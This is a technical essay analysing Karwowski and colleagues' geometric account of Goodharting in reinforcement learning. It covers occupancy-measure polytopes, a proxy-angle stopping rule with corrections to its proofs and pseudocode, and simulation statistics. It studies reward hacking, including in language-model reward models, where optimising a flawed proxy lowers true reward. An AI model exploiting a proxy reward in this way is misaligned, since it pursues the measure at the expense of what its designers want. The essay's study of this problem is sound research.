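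Adding a third starting state, Z, turns the square into a cube. Each state has probability 1/3, and r is the probability of taking the first action in Z. The proxy reward for the first action is 3, 2 and 1 in X, Y and Z, and the true reward is 3, 2 and −1. Both rewards are 0 for the second action. The projected angle is 31.0 degrees.

| Point on the path | p | q | r | Proxy return | True return |
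|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| First wall | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Second wall | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.92 | 1.42 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

The path moves first along (3, 2, 1), then along (0, 2, 1), and finally along (0, 0, 1). The second segment is 53.3 degrees from the proxy's direction, so the true return can fall there only if the true reward is more than 36.7 degrees from the proxy. In this example, the true return keeps rising. The third segment is 74.5 degrees from the proxy's direction, which lowers the threshold to 15.5 degrees, and the true return falls.

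Karwowski and colleagues describe this growing risk in terms of individual walls, which is wrong if taken literally. In the appendix, they claim that the angle between the proxy and the normal of the boundary decreases along the path. In the cube, that angle increases from 36.7 degrees at the first wall to 57.7 degrees at the second. In the main text, they claim instead that the path meets the boundary at an ever steeper angle. With a proxy of 5, 2 and 1, the angle becomes less steep, falling from 65.9 degrees at the first wall to 63.4 at the second. The proof does show that the path's angle to the proxy grows. The corresponding normal is the combined push of all the walls the path is pressing against. In the cube, that push points along (3, 2, 0) after the second wall and is 15.5 degrees from the proxy.

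The test from the square, which compares θ with the angle between the proxy and a wall's normal, works at the cube's first wall. At the second wall, it would compare 31.0 with 57.7 degrees and wrongly rule out a fall in the true reward.

The true return can recover after it starts to fall, even though later segments carry more risk. For example, a true reward of 3, −1 and 1 is 49.9 degrees from the same proxy. Its return rises from 0.50 to 0.94 at the first wall, falls to 0.92 at the second, and ends at 1.00. The drop height is zero, even though the true return fell along a whole segment. Only the proxy return must follow a curve that flattens steadily.

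### The three-state process in the paper

Karwowski and colleagues give their own example with several turns, a process with three states and two actions. Its polytope has three dimensions and eight deterministic policies. They ran exact steepest ascent here, instead of the entropy-based training that they had used for two states. The two reward functions at the ends of the range are:

| State and action | R0 | R1 |
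|---|---|---|
| First state, first action | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| First state, second action | 0.020 | 0.195 |
| Second state, first action | 0.191 | 0.110 |
| Second state, second action | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| Third state, first action | 0.263 | 0.161 |
| Third state, second action | 0.034 | 0.181 |

R0 is the true reward, and the five proxies lie on the straight line between R0 and R1. For each proxy, they plot the cosine of the angle between the direction of travel and the projected proxy. The cosine falls where the path meets a wall and never rises, which agrees with the proof. Their stopping rule compares the cosine with a threshold that depends on how far the proxy is from the true reward. They describe the outcome for four of the five proxies. For the two closest to the true reward, the cosine never crosses the threshold, so optimisation runs to the end. The two furthest away cross their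 thresholds at a turn, and the rule stops optimisation immediately afterwards.

The transition tables show where the conflict lies. From either of the first two states, the agent never reaches the third. The first action in the first state mostly keeps the agent there, and the second action in the second state mostly sends it to the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, these choices are best under both R0 and R1, because both give higher rewards in the first state. Returns are linear in the reward, so the same choices are also best for every proxy between R0 and R1.

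The final policies can therefore differ from the true optimum only in the third state. There, the true reward is 0.229 higher for the first action than for the second, while R1 is 0.020 higher for the second.

### Which algorithms follow the path?

Hardly anyone trains an agent by steepest ascent through occupancy measures, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the same path, because steepest ascent resembles gradient-based optimisation. They also report that the two methods in their experiments approximate steepest ascent, but they don't prove this or measure how close the approximation is.

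One of those methods is the maximum-entropy training described earlier. The other, Boltzmann rationality, first computes Q*(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q*(s, a)/α). Behaviour is nearly random when α is large and nearly optimal when α is small. Even the most random policy on the resulting path relies on Q*, so the path isn't a record of learning.

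Both methods give every action a positive probability for any α above zero, so their paths stay inside Ω, as the maximum-entropy path did in the square.

Theory on natural policy gradient methods relates such paths to steepest ascent. These methods adjust a policy in the steepest direction but measure the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) treats several of them as gradient flows inside the polytope. A gradient flow is steepest ascent in continuous time, and "steepest" depends on how one measures distance. For one version, *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) uses the Fisher-Rao metric, in which the squared length of a small step is the sum of (change in entry)² / entry. The same change counts as longer when the entry is near zero, so the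 flow slows and bends before it reaches a wall.

With a single state, the flow starting from the random policy gives each action a probability at time t proportional to e^(tR), which is exactly the maximum-entropy policy with α = 1/t. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that in discounted processes with many states, the maximum-entropy policies also trace a gradient flow of the return without the entropy bonus, in a metric common in natural policy gradient methods. So the expectation of Karwowski and colleagues is partly right, because maximum-entropy training does follow a steepest path, but under a different measure of distance from the one that defines their angles.

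The choice of measure can determine whether the true return rises at all. An example is the earlier process with one decision per episode and two states, changed so that X occurs with probability 3/4 and Y with probability 1/4. The proxy reward is 1 for the first action in X and 2 for the first action in Y. The true rewards for these actions are −1 and 1, and the projected angle is 71.6 degrees. Steepest ascent raises the true return from −0.25 to −0.19 at the first wall, then lowers it to −0.5. Maximum-entropy training starts and ends with the same two policies, but the true return falls from the first step. This is because it initially raises q twice as fast as p, in proportion to the proxy rewards, even though X occurs three times as often as Y. Boltzmann rationality does the same, because the two methods coincide when there is only one decision.

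The guarantee that the true return rises until the first wall for any angle below 90 degrees is therefore specific to steepest ascent in ordinary distance. Karwowski and colleagues also expect most training methods to share the falling slope, at least approximately. If Y is instead the common state, with probability 3/4, the slope of the maximum-entropy path under the same proxy increases by about 5 percent, until α is roughly 0.7, before it starts to fall. Their expectation still holds approximately in this small example, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

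### The route also depends on the parametrisation

The forum reader who asked about sliding along a wall also doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles ascent through a polytope of occupancy measures. A language model's outputs share parameters rather than each having a separately stored probability, so training that makes one output more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

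The effect of this sharing is worked out for a simple case by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They consider a single prompt and a finite set of outputs. Each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and the policy chooses y with a probability proportional to e^(φ(y) · w), where w is the vector of trainable parameters. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to w. The score φ(y) · w then changes at the rate

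Σ_z π(z) × (proxy reward of z − average proxy reward) × φ(z) · φ(y)

An output gains from its own above-average reward, and it also gains or loses through every output that has similar features.

In the one-state process with rewards 5, 4 and 0, suppose the three feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The first step from the random policy then goes along (2, 1, −3), the direction of steepest ascent. If the features of the first and third actions overlap instead, with φ(1) · φ(3) = 0.8 and everything else unchanged, the policy can still take on any set of positive probabilities. But the update that makes the third action less likely now also lowers the first action's probability, even though the first action has the highest proxy reward. The initial direction is 46.4 degrees away from steepest ascent. If the true reward is positive for the first action and zero for the others,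 its projected angle to the proxy is 49.1 degrees. The true return rises at the first step with perpendicular features and falls with the overlapping ones. The two rewards, the polytope and the starting policy are the same in both cases, so the projected angle is also the same and doesn't determine whether the true return initially rises or falls.

Shang and colleagues classify errors in a proxy reward by their effect on training. Some are harmful because a bad output gets a high proxy reward and training makes it more likely. Others are benign because an output whose proxy reward is wrong but still below the initial average will usually gain no probability, provided that the features fit the rewards reasonably well.

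A wrong reward for a very unlikely output is also benign, at least for a while, but the condition for this is strict. Suppose feature vectors have length at most 1 and reward errors are at most 1. Training on the proxy is then guaranteed to stay within 0.01 of training on the true reward in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) for one unit of time only if the affected outputs start with a combined probability below one in a million. For two units of time the figure is about one in 24 billion, so the guarantee offers little reassurance about a proxy that is optimised for a long time.

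Their most surprising category is the beneficial error, which makes the true return rise faster than training on the true reward would. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5, and a bad output has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.49. With perpendicular features of length 1, the mediocre output's score grows at a rate of 0.12 and the best output's at 0.0074, sixteen times more slowly. The policy moves towards the mediocre output, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall near such outputs for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of 0 prevents this by making its score fall while the best output's score rises.

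Their proofs assume one prompt, this simple form of policy and exact gradients, none of which holds when people train real language models. They also tested the idea on models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model of people's preferences supplies the proxy reward. Such a reward model is usually scored by the share of comparisons in which it ranks the preferred output first. Versions of that score that account for the harm from each error were typically better predictors of the language model's performance after training, although the correlation was still weak in some cases. In tasks with automatic checking, they found that partial credit can hinder training if the initial model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

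## A rule that stops before any candidate reward can fall

Designers who don't know the true reward can't track its return and stop training at the peak. They may believe, however, that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. All rewards within that angle form the reward cone, and each is a candidate for the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues use this belief to build a rule that stops training on the proxy before the first step that would lower any candidate's return.

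The cone contains infinitely many rewards, but the test uses only the proxy. Let A be the current policy and B the next one. By their Theorem 1, some reward in the cone has a lower return at B than at A exactly when

[J1(B) − J1(A)] / ‖ηB − ηA‖ < sin θ × ‖MR1‖

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance through the polytope, which on a segment of steepest ascent is the slope. ‖MR1‖, on the right side, is the largest possible slope. The slope therefore has to stay above a fixed share of its maximum. That share is 34 percent for a cone of 20 degrees, 50 percent for 30 degrees and 87 percent for 60 degrees.

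### Adding two angles

Write d = ηB − ηA for the step and β for the angle between d and the projected proxy. As on a segment of steepest ascent, the proxy return gained per unit of distance is ‖MR1‖ cos β, so the condition becomes cos β < sin θ. The sine of θ is the cosine of 90° − θ, and a cosine shrinks as its angle grows, so for θ up to 90 degrees the condition is the same as

β + θ > 90°

One half of the proof is the same argument as for the segments of a path. A reward in the cone makes an angle of at most β + θ with the step, and its return falls only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees.

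For the other half, suppose that β + θ exceeds 90 degrees. As at a single wall, we turn the proxy's arrow by θ directly away from d, in the plane that contains both. The arrow is then at an angle of β + θ to the step, so the return under this new reward falls. If β + θ exceeds 180 degrees, we stop the turn at 180, where the arrow points directly against the step and the return still falls. Any vector with one entry per state-action pair is a reward, so the turned arrow represents a reward in the cone, which completes the proof.

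The test from the square, θ > ψ, is a special case, because a path sliding along a single wall has β = 90° − ψ. The theorem also applies to any two policies, however they were produced. In the earlier process where X occurs three times as often as Y, maximum-entropy training lowers the true return from the first step. That step is 29.7 degrees from the proxy's direction, and the true reward is 71.6 degrees from the proxy. The sum is 101.3 degrees, so the rule stops at once and returns the random policy.

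### The algorithm, and a run on the square

For steepest ascent, the procedure is short:

1. Compute MR1 and its length. Start at the occupancy measure of the uniformly random policy.
2. Find the permitted direction in which the proxy return rises fastest, and note the slope.
3. Stop if the slope is zero or negative, or if it is below sin θ × ‖MR1‖.
4. Otherwise, move in that direction until a wall blocks the way, then return to step 2.
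5. After stopping, recover the policy from the occupancy measure.

In the square, proxy A is 36.9 degrees from the true reward. With θ set to that angle, sin θ is 0.6 and ‖MR1‖ is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The first segment has slope 2.24 and takes the path to the right-hand wall at p = 1 and q = 2/3. The next segment would run up the wall with slope 0.71, below the threshold, so the rule stops. The true return there is 1.17, compared with 1.00 at the corner. A quarter of the directions in the cone, including the true reward's, belong to rewards that would have fallen along the wall.

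The stopping point is easier to calculate in processes like the square, where the starting states are equally likely and each offers one choice between two actions. A state's advantage is the difference between the proxy rewards of its two actions. Each state contributes to the squared length of MR1 in proportion to its squared advantage, and this contribution drops out of the slope once the choice in that state becomes deterministic. The rule therefore stops as soon as the states with deterministic choices account for more than cos²θ of the total. For an angle of 36.9 degrees, this limit is 64 percent. Under proxy A, state X alone accounts for 90 percent, so the rule stops once the choice in X becomes deterministic.

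The rule can stop while the policy is still random in many states. Suppose there are many states, with advantages drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the rule stops, the choice is deterministic in about 42 percent of the states if θ = 20 degrees, and in about 19 percent if θ = 36.9 degrees. A reader of the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues suspected this, and worried that such an agent would be unpredictable and could collect a low true return in individual runs. The worry is justified, because the theorem covers only expected returns. When the rule stops the optimisation of proxy A in the square, a third of all episodes still end with a true reward of −1.

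### Corrections to the published version

Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for any θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, the cone keeps growing while sin θ shrinks, which lowers the threshold. At θ = 120 degrees, the threshold is 87 percent of the largest slope, so the first segment passes the test, even though the cone now contains rewards 120 degrees from the proxy whose returns fall along that segment. At 180 degrees, the threshold is zero, and the rule would allow every step that raises the proxy return, although the cone includes the proxy's opposite. The proof goes wrong where it replaces β > 90° − θ with cos β < sin θ. For θ above 90 degrees, 90° − θ is negative, so the first inequality holds for every β, but the second fails when β is small. With a bound above 90 degrees, every step lowers the return of some candidate reward, so the only safe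 choice is to stay at the starting policy.

The loop in the published pseudocode continues while the slope is at most the threshold, but it should continue while the slope is at least the threshold. On proxy A, the printed version stops before its first step and returns the random policy. The three-state example run in the appendix follows the corrected rule, so the mistake seems to be confined to the pseudocode.

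The same line of pseudocode uses the length of R1, but the theorem uses the length of MR1. This makes little difference for proxy A, whose unprojected length is 3.16. But adding a bonus of 100 to every action, which doesn't change any preferences, raises that length to 202 and the threshold to 121. The program would then stay at the random policy, even with the inequality corrected.

Another misprint, in the definition of the cone for the corollary below, sets the projected length of every candidate equal to θ, which is an angle. The accompanying explanation has "a given magnitude" instead, and a later result in the paper fixes the length at ‖MR1‖. Any fixed positive length gives the same comparisons between policies, so the misprint matters only at θ = 0, where it would make every candidate a zero reward.

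### Does the stop give the best worst case?

The corollary makes the stronger claim that if the slope never increases along the path, no policy on the path has a higher worst-case return over the cone of candidate rewards than the policy where the rule stops.

The worst case is meaningful only if the returns have a common level as well as a common scale. A penalty of 1,000 for every action lowers returns without changing the angle or length of the projected reward, so without a fixed level the worst case has no lower limit. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this by computing returns from projected rewards. In the example below, such a return is the gain over the random policy.

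They prove the theorem but give no separate proof of the corollary, which seems to follow immediately. No candidate falls up to the stop, so the worst case can't fall either. After the stop some candidate does fall, but it need not be the one with the lowest return.

A cube is enough for a counterexample. Take three equally likely starting states with one two-way choice in each, and let the proxy advantages be 6, 3 and 2. Measure positions from the centre of the cube in units of half its side, so that each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Scale the proxy and all candidates to length 1, which makes the proxy's arrow u1 = (6, 3, 2)/7. For a policy at position x, the worst-case gain over a cone of angle θ is

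cos θ × (x · u1) − sin θ × (length of the part of x perpendicular to u1)

as long as x is no more than 180° − θ from the proxy. With θ = 20 degrees, the threshold for the slope is 0.342.

| Point on the path | Position | Slope of the next segment | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0 |
| First wall | (1, 1/2, 1/3) | 0.515 | 1.096 |
| Second wall | (1, 1, 2/3) | 0.286 | 1.211 |
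| End | (1, 1, 1) | none | 1.228 |

The rule stops at the second wall, where the worst-case gain is 1.211. The slope falls at each turn, as the corollary requires, but continuing to the end would have given a gain of 1.228.

The candidate that loses most on the last segment is (0.893, 0.446, −0.059). Its gain drops from 1.300 to 1.280 but remains above the worst case. The candidate with the lowest gain at the stop is (0.982, 0.159, 0.106), and its gain rises from 1.211 to 1.246 on the last segment.

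No other policy in the cube has a higher worst-case gain than the final corner, (1, 1, 1). The least favourable candidate there is (0.968, 0.249, 0.010). Its entries are all positive, so its return is highest at that corner, where it is 1.228. Every other policy gains less than 1.228 under this candidate.

The corollary does hold when the rule stops at the first wall and returns are measured from the starting policy. The path to that wall is straight, so all candidate rewards on the edge of the cone share the smallest gain, including the one that falls next. For proxy A in the square, with the same units and scaling, the worst-case gain is 0.84 at the wall and 0.63 at the corner.

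The rule guarantees that no reward in the cone falls at any step taken. This is stricter than requiring a good worst case, and in the cube it makes the worst-case gain 1.3 percent smaller than the best achievable. Karwowski and colleagues write that ascent past the stop would lower "exactly one reward function" in the cone. That could be right on a smooth path, at the instant the slope crosses the threshold. Where the path has corners, the slope jumps past the threshold, and continuing would lower a whole region of candidates at once. In the cube that region takes up about 4 percent of the cone, and the other candidates would have gained. Designers who care only about the worst case can optimise it directly, without following the proxy's path.

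### The bound on the angle

The guarantee depends above all on θ being at least as large as the real angle. Suppose the designers of proxy A wrongly believe it is within 18 degrees of the true reward. The threshold drops to 31 percent of the largest slope, but the slope along the wall is 32 percent of the largest, so training continues to the corner. The true return ends at 1.00, the same as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is invalid, the outcome can be as bad as plain optimisation.

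A bound that is too large is safe but may give up some return. Training can only stop at a turn, so the stopping point jumps as θ changes. In the cube with advantages 6, 3 and 2, any bound up to 16.6 degrees lets training finish, a bound between 16.6 and 31.0 degrees stops it at the second wall, and a larger one stops it at the first.

Where would the bound come from? Karwowski and colleagues suggest inferring it from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, if the proxy is a learned reward, or measuring the angle with an expensive method such as expert judgement. Inferring it from how well the proxy fits its training data is risky. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) put the difficulty into the title of a paper: *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. (Regret is the return lost by comparison with the best policy.)

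Expert judgement also fails if the experts consider only states where the proxy and the true reward agree. In the square, proxy A and the true reward agree perfectly in state X. Experts who judged only what happens in X would estimate an angle of zero, and with θ = 0 the rule never stops training before the proxy's optimum. In the forum discussion, a co-author of the paper explained that the angle weights all states and actions equally, while a policy visits some far more than others. Two rewards can therefore seem close on the behaviour seen so far and still be far apart in angle. The co-author also conceded that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate.

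One reader in the same discussion expected the rule to stop too early to be useful. In the video game *Super Mario*, suppose the proxy gives a point for every unit of movement to the right. A reward for falling into a pit also rises at first, because an agent that moves right reaches the pit more often than one that presses buttons at random. If every reward that initially improves is a candidate, training has to stop before the agent learns to jump. But those candidates form a cone of 90 degrees, and for a cone that wide the rule does stop at the first wall. A commenter replied that a smaller bound on the angle may exclude the pit reward, but that how to obtain one was a big question, and did not yet think highly of any of the theoretical or empirical ideas for doing so. The objection is therefore strong if we have only a vague belief that the proxy is "roughly right", but much weaker if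 someone can justify a bound of 20 degrees.

### Rewards on single steps and a finite list of states

The theorem also assumes that the true objective is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The true return is the dot product of the reward and the occupancy measure only if this assumption holds. Skalse and Abate (2023) examine objectives that such rewards cannot express in *On the limitations of Markovian rewards to express multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks*.

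Suppose that in state X of the square, the first action shows a pupil an easy exercise and the second a hard one, and that the designers want 80 percent of the exercises to be easy. No Markov reward has this mixture as its only optimum, because every Markov reward has an optimal deterministic policy. Under proxy A, the probability p of an easy exercise rises from 0.5 to 1 on the first segment. The designers' objective peaks when p reaches 0.8 and then declines. This happens inside the polytope, where the slope is at its maximum, so the rule can't stop training for any θ below 90 degrees.

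A finite list of states matters because the angle counts every entry of the reward vector once. Suppose the agent can see the colour of the wall in state Y, and the wall has one of k equally likely colours that make no difference to any reward. Y then becomes k states. The cosine of the angle between proxy A and the true reward changes from 0.8 to

(9 − k) / (9 + k)

With four colours the angle is 67.4 degrees, and with nine it is 90 degrees, because the error in Y now appears in k places while the agreement in X still appears in one. A bound on θ is valid only for the list of states used to establish it. Continuous states, such as positions and speeds, can be split indefinitely, so the designers would have to choose a weighting of states before they could define an angle. Skalse and colleagues also assume finite states and actions for their wider family of reward distances, and leave the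 continuous case to future work.

### Known transitions and occupancy measures

The designers need the transition probabilities to compute M. To compute the distance between two policies, they also need the occupancy measures, which also depend on how often episodes start in each state.

An error in any of these can make a harmful step look safe. Suppose the designers believe X and Y are equally likely, but Y actually occurs nine times out of ten. A training step under proxy A raises p and q by 0.1 each. The designers calculate that the step is 26.6 degrees from the proxy's direction, so it passes the test for θ = 36.9 degrees, but the true angle is 65.2 degrees, which would fail. They expect the true return not to fall, but it falls by 0.06.

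If the transitions are known, the occupancy measure of a policy is the solution of a linear system:

η = (I − γΠT)⁻¹ Πμ

T converts visits to state-action pairs into arrivals at states, and Π divides each state's visits among the actions according to the policy's probabilities. Karwowski and colleagues omit γ from this formula. This is another slip, because without γ the matrix has no inverse in a process that never ends.

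They also describe the exact algorithm as infeasible because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. That isn't a good reason, because standard methods can find the steepest permitted direction without listing any corners. This direction is the permitted one closest to MR1. Finding it is a quadratic program (minimising a squared distance under linear constraints) with one variable for each state-action pair. The algorithm can still need a lot of computation in a large process, since the program has to be solved again at every turn.

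Without a model of the environment, designers can estimate visits from sampled episodes, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources and give noisy estimates. The ratio in the test is sensitive to noise because it divides one small difference by another. For example, two policies close to the random one in the square might be 0.01 apart in the direction of proxy A, which is about one thirty-seventh of the first segment. With 15,000 episodes for each policy, sampling noise adds as much to the estimated squared distance as the real distance does. The real gain in proxy return is 0.022, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.014. Overestimating the distance makes the rule stop too early, which is safe, but overestimating the gain can let training continue past the point where it should have stopped.

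Rough estimates of occupancy measures can still be useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes training with a penalty on the χ² divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and that of a trusted base policy. In four realistic settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback with a language model, this limited the exploitation of flawed proxies better than the usual penalty on changes in action probabilities. Although a penalty can work with an approximate distance, overestimating a single ratio is enough to break the stopping rule's guarantee.

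### Closely spaced checkpoints and a falling slope

The theorem compares two policies but does not cover what happens between them. This is not a problem for exact steepest ascent, because it moves in straight segments along which every return changes at a constant rate. Other training methods follow curved paths, and the designers see only the saved policies (checkpoints).

Suppose they train on proxy A and save only the first and last policies. The straight line between these is 26.6 degrees from the proxy's direction, so the final policy passes the test for θ = 36.9 degrees. It has a higher return than the random policy under every candidate reward, but the true return peaked and fell between the two checkpoints. If they save checkpoints very close together along the maximum-entropy path, the rule stops exactly at the peak, where the true return is 1.08, because the true reward lies on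 the edge of the cone, on the side where the return falls first. For a true reward nearer to the proxy, the rule would stop before the peak. Close spacing has a drawback when the occupancy measures are estimates, because the differences between neighbouring checkpoints shrink towards the level of the noise.

The last assumption is that the slope never increases. Karwowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds without it, because the rule still stops before the first step that lowers a candidate reward. However, the slope can recover after the rule has stopped. On the maximum-entropy path with Y as the common state, for example, the slope starts at 95.6 percent of the maximum and rises to nearly 100 percent before it declines. With a bound of 75 degrees the threshold is 96.6 percent, so the rule returns the random policy, even though a stretch of the path a little further on would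 have passed the test.

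## 30,400 simulated runs: how often true reward fell and what stopping cost

When the stopping rule ends training, any true return that further training would have gained is lost. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how often and how far the true return falls without it, and on how much is lost by stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues measured all three by training agents in many small simulated environments.

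### How they built the runs

The runs used four kinds of environment. A gridworld is a square board, 2 to 14 cells wide, on which the agent moves in one of four directions or waits, and the episode ends when it reaches either of two opposite corners. In a cliff world, the bottom row is a cliff, the agent must reach the lower right corner, and any move next to the cliff carries a 50 percent risk of falling in. A random process has 2 to 512 states, two to four actions and randomly chosen transition probabilities. In a tree, the agent starts at the root and picks one of two branches at each step. Half of the leaves end the episode, and the other half lead back to the root.

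The rewards were also random, within ranges that depended on the type of state. In most environments, terminal states had rewards between 0 and 1, and all other states had rewards between −1 and 0, except cliff cells, where the reward could be as low as −5. A second set of gridworlds had a random route between the two corners. Cells on the route had zero reward, and cells off it had rewards between −1 and 0. Karwowski and colleagues also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and set between 10 and 90 percent of the reward values to zero.

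For each environment they drew two such rewards, R0 and R1, treated R0 as the true reward, and blended the two:

Rₜ = (1 − t) R0 + t R1

Ten values of t between 0 and 1 gave ten proxies, from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. They then trained on every proxy with both maximum-entropy training and Boltzmann rationality, at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. Each environment therefore contributes 20 results, and the 30,400 results come from 1,520 environments. (The ranges listed in the paper would give 1,540 environments. The counts in its results table point to more cliff worlds and fewer trees than the text describes.)

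### Drop height and its alternatives

Goodharting is measured by drop height, which is the highest true return at any optimisation pressure minus the true return at the highest pressure. Returns are scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Karwowski and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their October 2023 version, which only changes the sign.

A true return that falls from the first step has a positive drop height, so they are not quite right to write that the drop height is nonzero if and only if the true return first rises and then falls. For example, the drop height is 0.25 for maximum-entropy training in the earlier process where X occurs three times as often as Y. The measure can also miss a fall if the true return later recovers, as happened for one of the true rewards in the cube.

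*Correlated Proxies* proposes different requirements for a definition of reward hacking, the broader term for high proxy reward with low true reward. A definition should exclude proxies that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward, and set a threshold of true return below which hacking has occurred. If the threshold in the square is the random policy's return of 0.5, training on proxy A doesn't count as hacking, despite its drop height of 0.08, because it ends at a true return of 1.0. The threshold is more useful than drop height for deciding whether to train at all, but less useful for deciding when to stop.

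Karwowski and colleagues also tried four more elaborate measures. The first multiplies the correlation between pressure and true return before the peak by the correlation after it. The second multiplies the slopes of lines fitted to the same two parts. The third multiplies the areas under the curve on either side of the peak, and the fourth multiplies the areas between that curve and the curve from training on the true reward. They report that all five measures were highly correlated, so they kept the simplest.

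Karwowski and colleagues can't have used the formulas as printed. The two based on correlations and slopes set any negative value to zero, so they return zero exactly when the true return falls after the peak. The third gives about 0.25 to a curve that stays close to 1 and barely falls, but only 0.06 to one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 and then falls steadily back to 0. The researchers checked the highest-scoring curves by eye and found strong Goodharting, so the errors are probably in the formulas and not in the code. When computing the correlations, they also left out all cases where the drop came at a pressure below 0.3, so the agreement holds only for later drops.

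### One result in five

The drop height was above zero in 19.3 percent of the results, or about 5,900 of them. These drops followed a roughly exponential distribution, so most were small. The count includes drops of any size, and numerical error may account for some of the smallest, because the algorithm that computed the policies stopped refining its estimates once an update changed them by less than 0.001. The count may also miss some drops, because the highest pressure tested was 0.99 and a fall that began at a higher pressure would not appear.

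Goodharting occurred in one in five runs, too few to support the claim in the paper's introduction that it occurs "with high probability". The paper's later description of it as common but not universal fits the result better.

However, the figure depends heavily on how the rewards were chosen. A reader of the forum post by Karwowski and colleagues pointed out that two random rewards in a space with many dimensions will nearly always be close to perpendicular, which makes Goodharting the general case, but called the assumption of random rewards "extremely dubious". The geometry is right, since the angle between two random vectors with no preferred direction typically differs from 90 degrees by about 6 degrees in 100 dimensions and about 0.6 degrees in 10,000.

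Karwowski and colleagues blended the two rewards to obtain a range of angles. If R0 and R1 are perpendicular after projection and equally long, the proxy is 26.6 degrees from the true reward at t = 1/3, 45 degrees at t = 1/2, and 63.4 degrees at t = 2/3. The spread of angles in the study therefore comes from the blending formula and could have been quite different.

The square shows how much this matters. Keep its true reward, use steepest ascent from the random policy, and change only the way of choosing proxies:

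| Proxies | Share with a positive drop height |
|---|---|
| Any direction within 18 degrees of the true reward | 0% |
| Ten evenly spaced blends with each of the two perpendicular rewards | 30% |
| Only the two perpendicular rewards | 50% |

The environment and the true reward are the same in every row. Under one of the two perpendicular rewards, the true return stays level until the wall and then falls. The drop height counts this fall even though the true return never rose first.

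The random rewards also have some agreement built in, because all their entries are negative. Two lists of random numbers between −1 and 0 are about 41 degrees apart, rather than 90. Projection removes the part of this agreement that raises or lowers every policy's return equally, but it leaves the preference for reaching a terminal state that two independently drawn rewards share in most of these environments.

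Another reader on the forum raised a more fundamental doubt about the sample, arguing that Goodhart's law is about generalisation and not approximation. In the classic story, the British paid for dead snakes to get rid of them, and people began to farm snakes. The number of dead snakes handed in was a fair measure of progress until the farms appeared, and then it had nothing to do with the aim. A proxy that blends the true reward with a random one is wrong in a different way, because its errors are scattered over all states and are unrelated to what the agent will learn to do. The simulations can therefore show that falls in true reward are easy to produce, but the 19.3 percent figure is not an estimate of how often they happen with proxies that people design.

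Experiments with language models give some evidence that the way a proxy is trained affects how much the true reward falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one reward model serves as the true reward and proxy models learn from its preferences. The experiments optimise the proxy by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward fell more when a random 25 percent of the preference labels were wrong, or when the proxy had less training data. In some cases it fell from the start.

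### What goes with a larger drop

Karwowski and colleagues generated new sets of random processes, varying one property at a time to find out what makes the drop larger. A correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variation in drop height that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| Property | Correlation with drop height | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Projected angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 8% |
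| Sparsity setting | −0.09 | 0.8% |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.4% |
| Randomness of the transitions | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Number of states | −0.01 | none found |

The angle is the only property here with more than a slight correlation. If the fit uses radians, the average drop height is about 0.005 at 30 degrees and 0.03 at 90 degrees. The drop tends to grow with the angle because a larger angle lets more walls lower the true return. The effect is weak because a larger angle need not mean a larger drop, even within a single process, as the proxies in the square showed.

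The angle also correlates moderately with the position of the peak (r = −0.34). The fitted peak is at a pressure of 0.99 for a proxy very close to the true reward and at 0.83 for one at 90 degrees. We would expect this from steepest ascent, because the path moves further from the proxy's direction at every turn, and with a closer proxy it has to move further from that direction before the true return can fall.

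The number of actions and the randomness of the transitions both have negligible effects on the drop, but Karwowski and colleagues make stronger claims about them than their fits support. They write that the number of actions has a surprisingly significant impact, but their fitted line puts the average drop at 0.0085 with two actions and 0.0070 with sixteen. They also write that the randomness of the transitions plays no role, but its correlation is about half as strong as the one for the number of actions and has a p-value of 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship.)

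The p-values look too small. They match a sample of about 10,000, which counts the ten proxies in each of the 1,000 environments as independent even though they share an environment and are blends of the same two rewards. With 1,000 independent observations, the correlation for the number of actions would have a p-value of about 0.06.

There is better evidence that the discount factor matters. The main text reports that Goodharting is less severe in myopic agents, which care little about later rewards. The fitted average drop roughly triples, from 0.003 at γ = 0 to 0.010 as γ approaches 1. Both values are small, and the much larger scatter between runs hides the increase in individual cases.

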